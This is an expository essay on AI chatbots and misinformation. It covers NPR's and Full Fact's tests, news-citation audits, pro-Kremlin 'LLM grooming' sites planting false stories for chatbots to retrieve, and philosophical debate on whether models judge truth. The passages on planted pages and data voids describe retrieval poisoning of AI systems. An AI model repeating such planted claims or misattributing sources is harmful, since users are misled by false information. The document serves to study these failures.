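
Ranking can only order the pages that exist. Researchers call a subject a data void when searches return few results from legitimate sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) connects this problem with attempts by hostile states to influence chatbots. If every page about an invented story repeats it, even a model that weighs sources well can judge the story only by its stored knowledge and any signs that the publishers are unreliable. Publishers can also ask AI companies' crawlers not to collect their pages, so the best report may never reach the model.

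The last two steps can fail even when the search succeeds. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* describes an answer in which Microsoft's Copilot gave the correct date of Pope Francis's death but still called him the current pope. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine.

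Users see only the final answer, so any of these errors can look like poor judgment by the model. If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, failures are independent, and any one failure spoils the answer, only about 77% of answers (0.95⁵) will be sound.

One way to separate finding evidence from judging a claim is to give a model good evidence and see whether it still makes mistakes. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models did better with curated evidence, so finding evidence was part of the difficulty. The task was also harder than telling true from false, because the models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had chosen.

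### Fifteen false narratives

NPR, the American public radio network, ran its test in mid-July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives, each with a fact check, that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a leading question that assumed it had, for example by asking why.

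They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with internet access, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. They also collected the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo sometimes show above their results.

NPR checked three things in each AI answer:

- whether it opened with an accurate answer or a challenge to the false premise
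- whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point
- whether it reached the right conclusion.

An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none counted as a complete failure, and the rest counted as muddled. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically.

The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, gives the counts behind the comparison with search engines:

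| | Number examined | Failed to challenge the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| Pages of search results | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries above search results | 62 | A higher rate than search results |

If about 75% of the chatbots' answers were debunks and 7% were complete failures, the remaining 18% or so were muddled. Meta AI's answer about the soldiers mixed a false attribution with a useful warning that it had found no official confirmation. The warning appeared only in the sixth paragraph and at the end, where many readers would miss it.

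The standard for search engines was also lenient. A results page passed if it had one sound link, even if every other link repeated the falsehood and the user had to pick the right one. The comparison therefore covers only the worst outcomes. It also uses only 15 narratives, so a single story with little reliable coverage could have caused several of the failures.

The chatbots' advantage probably didn't come from avoiding bad sources, because their answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search results did. Some answers assessed those sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.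 These sources may have misled the model, or few other sources may have covered the stories it got wrong.

The AI summaries varied so much between search engines that their average does not describe any one of them. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the falsehoods. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Microsoft told NPR that its answers are grounded in search results. A summary that closely follows the pages below it will tend to repeat their errors, which may explain Bing's results, though NPR did not test this.

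Google objected that many of the failed responses contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare. It also said it had updated some of the responses. Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed questions NPR had sent to Microsoft, so repeating the same 30 questions would now overstate any general improvement.

All the questions were in English. NPR also reports on a *Nature* study in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese.

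### Errors before and after a fact check

Two days before NPR's article, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published less encouraging results. Its researchers asked models about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels. They asked before and after the charity published its fact checks, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some models answered correctly once a fact check was out, but others were still wrong.

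Full Fact's figure of 39 is a count of errors, so it can't be compared with NPR's percentages. Even models that are usually right can produce 39 errors if a researcher asks enough questions.

The two organisations also accessed the models differently. NewsGuard typed its questions into the public chatbots, whereas Full Fact tested three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through APIs, which developers use to build models into their own software. Google replied that the claims "were consistently debunked" on the Gemini website. This is compatible with Full Fact's results, because a model may lack a search tool when used through an API. Without search, it has no access to fact checks published after its training.

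Timing could account for much of the remaining difference. NewsGuard had already checked all 15 narratives NPR used, while Full Fact asked some of its questions before publishing its own fact checks. Abu-Fadel reports research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others on false narratives with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of those that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the rest. At those rates, the same models would fail more than three times as often on a test of unchecked narratives as on a test of checked ones. Fact-checkers may choose claims that also attract other reliable coverage, so their articles may not explain the whole gap.

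New claims are especially difficult for chatbots to handle. NewsGuard (2025) audited 11 chatbots in June 2025 and found that six repeated the same false claim six days after it appeared.

Fake images may be harder to check than written claims about major events. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), Full Fact ran searches on screenshots from misleading videos it had already checked. Google's AI overviews got at least ten of the clips wrong. A screenshot may mostly match posts that spread the false story, which would leave the model with few other sources.

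Full Fact's later work also suggests that chatbots' performance depends on the subject. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. No model repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic questions, but some gave outdated figures as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. Some answers also changed from day to day. NPR's test could not detect such changes because it collected only one answer per question from each chatbot, 180 in total.

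### Audits of news answers and citations

Earlier audits mostly used genuine news. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran 1,600 queries, giving eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task should have been easy, because pasting any of the excerpts into Google brought up the original in the first three results.

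The tools failed about 60% of the time. The German broadcaster DW reported that the rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. These were failures of retrieval and citation, because the tools didn't have to decide whether anything was true. Some tools linked to copies of an article on other sites. Such a link can support an accurate summary and still credit the wrong publisher.

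Later in 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, which took part, reports that the assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time. The journalists considered accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, so the figure is not a rate of false statements.

Companies have since replaced many of the models in these tests, but citations are still a weak point. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. This rate is not directly comparable to the Tow Center's 60% or the broadcasters' 45%, because it counts single claims, while the Tow Center counted misidentified articles and the broadcasters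 counted whole answers.

In a test from May 2026, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This result looks worse than NPR's because NPR checked only the central claims. An answer with 20 facts, each with a 98% chance of being right, has a 33% chance of containing an error if the errors are unrelated. Forum AI also used AI judges, which agreed with the consensus of its experts 86% of the time, according to its *Introducing NewsBench*.

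NewsGuard's repeated audits better show how chatbots changed over time. The Decoder reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of responses containing false information rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. The share that debunked the claims therefore rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, an increase of 9 percentage points, compared with 17 across all questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to AI companies' decisions to give the chatbots web access and make them answer more questions.

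The 35% can't be compared directly with NPR's results either. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its audits imitate three kinds of user, including one who wants to produce propaganda. NPR used only neutral and leading questions.

### Sites built to feed chatbots

Some publishers of false stories try to reach chatbots instead of human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites described in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or roughly 17,000 articles per claim. Repetition swayed models in controlled tests, so this much copying could plausibly sway chatbots if enough of the pages reached them.

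Estimates of the effect differ widely. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney summary (UTS, 2025). The two tests used different prompts, and the second used only 13, so neither gives a good estimate for ordinary questions.

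Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots refer to such sites because of gaps in the available information rather than successful manipulation. The two explanations overlap, since someone who plants a story can choose a subject that reliable outlets haven't covered. Lawfare describes how stories from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, spread through so many fringe outlets that they eventually reach search results, even if nobody aims them at a chatbot.

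The audits count false answers and citations, but these counts don't measure the effect of planted pages. A chatbot that cites a planted page may be repeating it or warning against it, and a false answer may have another cause. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to ask the same questions with the planted pages removed from the search results.

In its 2026 test, NewsGuard found that chatbots failed more often in Mandarin than in English (33% compared with 24%) and sometimes cited planted pages. Asked about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Copilot repeated the false claim and cited AmigoNews.net, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. DeepSeek cited the Mandarin site of the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. In NPR's test, ChatGPT had traced the petition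 figures to Chinese state media and told the user so.

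## Whether any of this counts as judging truth

When ChatGPT traced the Taiwan petition figures to Chinese state media, it did what a careful reader would do. People who agree on that can still disagree about whether it judged whether the figures were true. Some argue that a language model can't judge truth at all, whatever it writes. Others set conditions for judging that a model might meet or fail. One can also measure what a model can do without asking whether it really judges.

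### The argument from missing machinery

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make the case against models in roughly three steps:

1. A model learns how text continues and draws its answers from the resulting probabilities. True and false continuations come from the same distribution.
2. Judging truth takes machinery for referring to the world, checking claims, and holding or revising beliefs.
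3. Models lack this machinery, so their output is not judgment even when it matches what a good judge would say.

They support the last step by comparing seven stages of human judgment with what a model does instead. People start from perception, make sense of whole situations and remember events, while models start from text, cut it into tokens and rely on associations between words. In this account, people also have goals, reason about causes, notice when they are unsure and face consequences for being wrong, and models do none of these things.

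Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of claims, giving the user "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". This doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong. If a chatbot correctly says that the bridge opened in 1931, the user still hasn't seen the conflicting dates or weighed the evidence. The researchers expect the problem to grow as models improve, because persuasive answers make checking easier to skip.

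It is reasonable to worry that users accept a model's answers without weighing the evidence, but the same worry applies to any trusted source. A patient who simply accepts a diagnosis hasn't weighed the evidence either, though the doctor may have judged it well. So the user's passivity doesn't show that the model failed to judge.

The claims about models need their own evidence, and some are too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models entirely lack metacognition (awareness of their own uncertainty) and must always produce an answer, but Gemini 4 Argon declined or only partially answered nearly all the questions it didn't get right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would reply that "I'm not sure" is only more text and doesn't reflect internal confidence. However, Sadeghi and Becker made models abstain more often by steering them along an internal "unknown" direction, so those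 words can depend on something inside the model.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also propose testing whether a model abstains when it should, changes its conclusions when causes change, and still performs well when familiar correlations break down. Good results ought to count against their view. But they also say that Epistemia persists when outputs are accurate and calibrated, because it comes from the architecture. If no result could count against that claim, it is a definition of judgment rather than a finding about models.

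### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who need some idea of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this distinction to language models. They conclude that ChatGPT's output is bullshit because its designers built it to produce text that looks like statements of fact, and a program can't be concerned with truth. They mean at least "soft" bullshit, which, unlike the "hard" kind, involves no intent to mislead anyone about the speaker's attitude to truth.

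This charge doesn't depend on errors either. As *The Polite Liar* (2025) explains, disregard for the truth defines bullshit, and falsity doesn't.

"Concern for truth" could mean caring about it, which no test of a model's answers could establish. It could also mean that the truth affects what the model writes. That can be tested, and the result may vary with training. *The Polite Liar* argues that a system is bullshitting if its reward does not depend on whether its answers are true. By that standard, the charge fits a model rewarded only for sounding helpful better than one rewarded for right answers and penalized for wrong ones.

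*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures indifference to truth with a Bullshit Index, which is high when a model's claims have little connection to its beliefs. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would score low, because a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth. The researchers compare the index before and after training on human feedback. The index is meaningful only if models have something like beliefs, so anyone who uses it to show indifference can't also hold that models have no beliefs.

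### What "it only predicts text" can show

Both arguments rely on the fact that pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this reasoning confuses a system's goal with its method of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, but they still track the truth in some areas as a by-product. The model in the toy world of true and false pairs likewise learned to check a statement because doing so helped it predict the next token.

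The premise does support the weaker conclusion that pretraining doesn't push a model to learn the truth where the truth doesn't help it predict text, as with the misprinted bridge date.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a version of the argument that this reply doesn't answer. They grant that a model may represent the world, perhaps accurately. But they argue that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false, such as that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. A base model's internal states work as they should if they help predict the training text, even if they represent the world falsely. They conclude that those states aren't beliefs, but can become beliefs if later training rewards truthful answers.

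This makes belief depend on what the developers intended. A model trained on text that someone selected for being true might have beliefs, while an identical model trained on the same text by chance might not. No experiment on the two models could tell them apart. The evolution example is also a problem for this view, because if the selecting process sets the standard, human brain states should be judged by whether they lead to offspring rather than by whether they are true.

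### Holding people to the same standard

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that human judgment is slow and biased, but say that evidence and other people keep correcting it. They also describe how readily people judge without evidence. People treat ease of reading as a sign that a text is accurate, and jurors in a mock trial found confident witnesses more credible. In another experiment, people trusted a confident eyewitness over a cautious one, and learned to discount misplaced confidence only with experience.

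Someone who reads "1932" on two travel sites and repeats it has a belief about the bridge without having checked it. If relying on fluency, repetition or authority ruled out judgment, people would often fail to judge too. Still, a person may be embarrassed by the mistake and remember it next month, while a model's weights stay fixed after training. A person can also call the archive, though a model with a search tool can at least look for the archive's page.

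### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief. Each one points to a kind of experiment:

| Condition | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The internal signal is right about settled facts that the model should know | Train a probe on true and false statements, then try it on new ones |
| Coherence | The signal is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | Compare "A is to the left of B" with "B is to the right of A", or a statement with its negation |
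| Uniformity | The same method of reading the signal works on different subjects | Train a probe on cities and test it on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the signal when it answers | Change the signal and see whether the answers get worse |

To illustrate the last test, suppose a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

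No single condition is enough. A test set has to use undisputed facts, and for these the true statements are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that are easy to verify online. A probe that detects either of those properties instead of truth could therefore look both accurate and coherent.

Truth probes have done best on accuracy. They were less uniform when a model had to combine several facts, and steering with them seldom corrected a wrong answer. Most of that work used fairly small models. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if nothing in a model meets their conditions for belief, it is probably not useful to say the model has beliefs, so evidence could count against their view. But the conditions are matters of degree with no set threshold, so mixed results like these don't settle whether models have beliefs.

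Uniformity is also partly for the researchers' convenience, since a signal stored differently for every topic would be hard to read. Nobody requires human brains to store beliefs in one readable form. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, which matters a lot when sources conflict. A model could meet all four conditions on settled facts and still count two copies of the same report as two independent sources.

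### Whether models should be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being "arational". A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because the norms of reason don't apply to it. They consider base models arational too. The web contains contradictions, so a base model that reproduces them is doing what it was trained to do. A model trained to be truthful is different, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

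The same applies to degrees of belief. Suppose the bridge must have opened in 1931 or 1932, and a model gives 1931 a probability of 70% and 1932 a probability of 50%. Its squared errors add up to 0.34 if 1931 is right and 0.74 if 1932 is right. Lowering the probabilities to 60% and 40% reduces these totals to 0.32 and 0.72, so the model does better whichever year is right. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent probabilities can always be improved in this way. Anyone who aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent.

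It is harder to tell whether a model that contradicts itself has broken the norm or has faithfully learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues describe related work that trained a model from scratch on data with a controlled amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities tracked that amount, but current methods of updating models fell far short of Bayes' rule.

They also argue that norms for revising beliefs don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence to a model. A document in the prompt seems an obvious candidate. Kawada and Kellis measured how much such evidence changed a model's answer, and compared the change with what Bayes' rule prescribes.

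### Doubts about measuring confidence

To define a model's confidence in a claim, Hofweber and colleagues ask "Is it the case that...?" and use the probabilities of the possible replies:

confidence = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

Suppose "yes", "yeah" and similar replies have a total probability of 54%, "no" and its equivalents have 6%, and evasions have the rest. The confidence in "yes" is then 0.54 ÷ 0.60, or 90%.

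Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider nearly the same formula and reject it. They object that it counts "yes" because of what the word means but ignores "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. Hofweber and colleagues leave hedges out deliberately so they can ask separately whether a model's hedges fit its confidence. But the formula can also produce different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and there is no obvious reason to prefer one wording.

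Other ways of measuring a model's confidence have problems too. A single stated confidence is one random draw from several that the model could have produced. The results of repeated sampling depend on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. If the model gives "1931" and "1932" probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, then "1931" will make up 94% of the answers at 0.5 and 67% at 2. The user chose the temperature, so this change can't reflect a change in the model's confidence.

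Keeling and Street accept that sampling at a temperature of 1, with no further limits, would avoid this distortion, but they still want a reason to think that an answer's frequency reveals confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues have since given part of that reason by explaining why the frequencies match accuracy in base models. Their explanation doesn't require a mental state of confidence, and the match often breaks down after post-training. Keeling and Street conclude that models may have degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual measurements might miss them.

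### Separating what someone believes from what is true

A model that reads "the travel site says 1932" has to distinguish the site's claim from the fact. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested a simple form of this ability in a set of 13,000 questions. The prompt states "I believe that" and a claim, then asks whether the user believes it. The correct answer is yes, even if the claim is false. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the claim was true, but only 64.4% when it was false.

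The later published version covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's, such as "Mary's", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. The newer models could evidently distinguish Mary's beliefs from the truth, so a general inability to separate the two can't explain their errors about the user. They tended to correct the user instead of answering the question.

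*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) supports that explanation. Nguyen and Salim tested ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were 50 points more accurate on true claims than false ones after "I vaguely remember", and 28 points more accurate after "I believe". After "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points less accurate on true claims. When the models checked the facts in their reasoning about false claims, they reached the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when they didn't.

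Telling models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four common verbs. Telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models had the ability but confused one task with another. This is probably right, although the correct answer to every question was "yes", so an instruction that simply made models say "yes" more often would also have raised the score.

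Psychologists use a harder test in which a character has a false belief, for example about where a toy is, because they didn't see someone move it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that earlier studies commonly found some sensitivity to such beliefs in models, but less than in people, and that small changes to the story could undo it. In that paper's own tests of 41 open models, sensitivity increased with model size, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). These results suggest a fragile ability that grows with scale, although Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models have no means of representing what different people believe.

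### Asking only what a system can do

A deflationary approach is to set aside whether a model judges truth and study which tasks it can do. Keeling and Street discuss a version of this approach for confidence, in which calibrated probabilities are useful whether or not the model has corresponding degrees of belief.

When sources contradict each other, separate tests can show whether a model notices the conflict, identifies the better source, follows it and tells the reader. People can take the same tests. The results reveal differences that a single verdict on whether a model "judges" truth would hide. For example, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol could both identify the source with the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol followed it.

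This approach has trouble accounting for honesty. Keeling and Street point out that researchers want models to report their own confidence, but a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Calling a false answer a lie rather than a mistake also requires some account of what the model believes.

A list of abilities also doesn't explain why a model passes a test, and the explanation may matter in new situations. Zheng, Cao and colleagues give an example in *Assertion and Belief* (2026), using sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Such a sentence could be true, since gates are often closed without people believing it, but it is absurd to assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore described this puzzle in 1942.

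Twelve models, mostly open ones, rated such sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. They accepted these sentences more often when a character was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment. This context raised acceptance by 53 points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 for an ordinary sentence. Their responses seemed to reflect the fact that asserting something commits the speaker to believing it.

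Zheng and colleagues then asked what Robin could say if her evidence showed that the gate was closed but she believed it wasn't. The models answered that she could say only that it wasn't closed. Yet when asked separately who might say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", their answers included a speaker in the same position as Robin. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models applied a remembered rule about the paradox instead of working out what a speaker must believe.

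The mismatch alone is limited evidence, because a listener can take into account that other speakers say things the listener never would. But the models had passed the simpler tests, and the researchers found the mismatch only because they examined how the models reached their verdicts.
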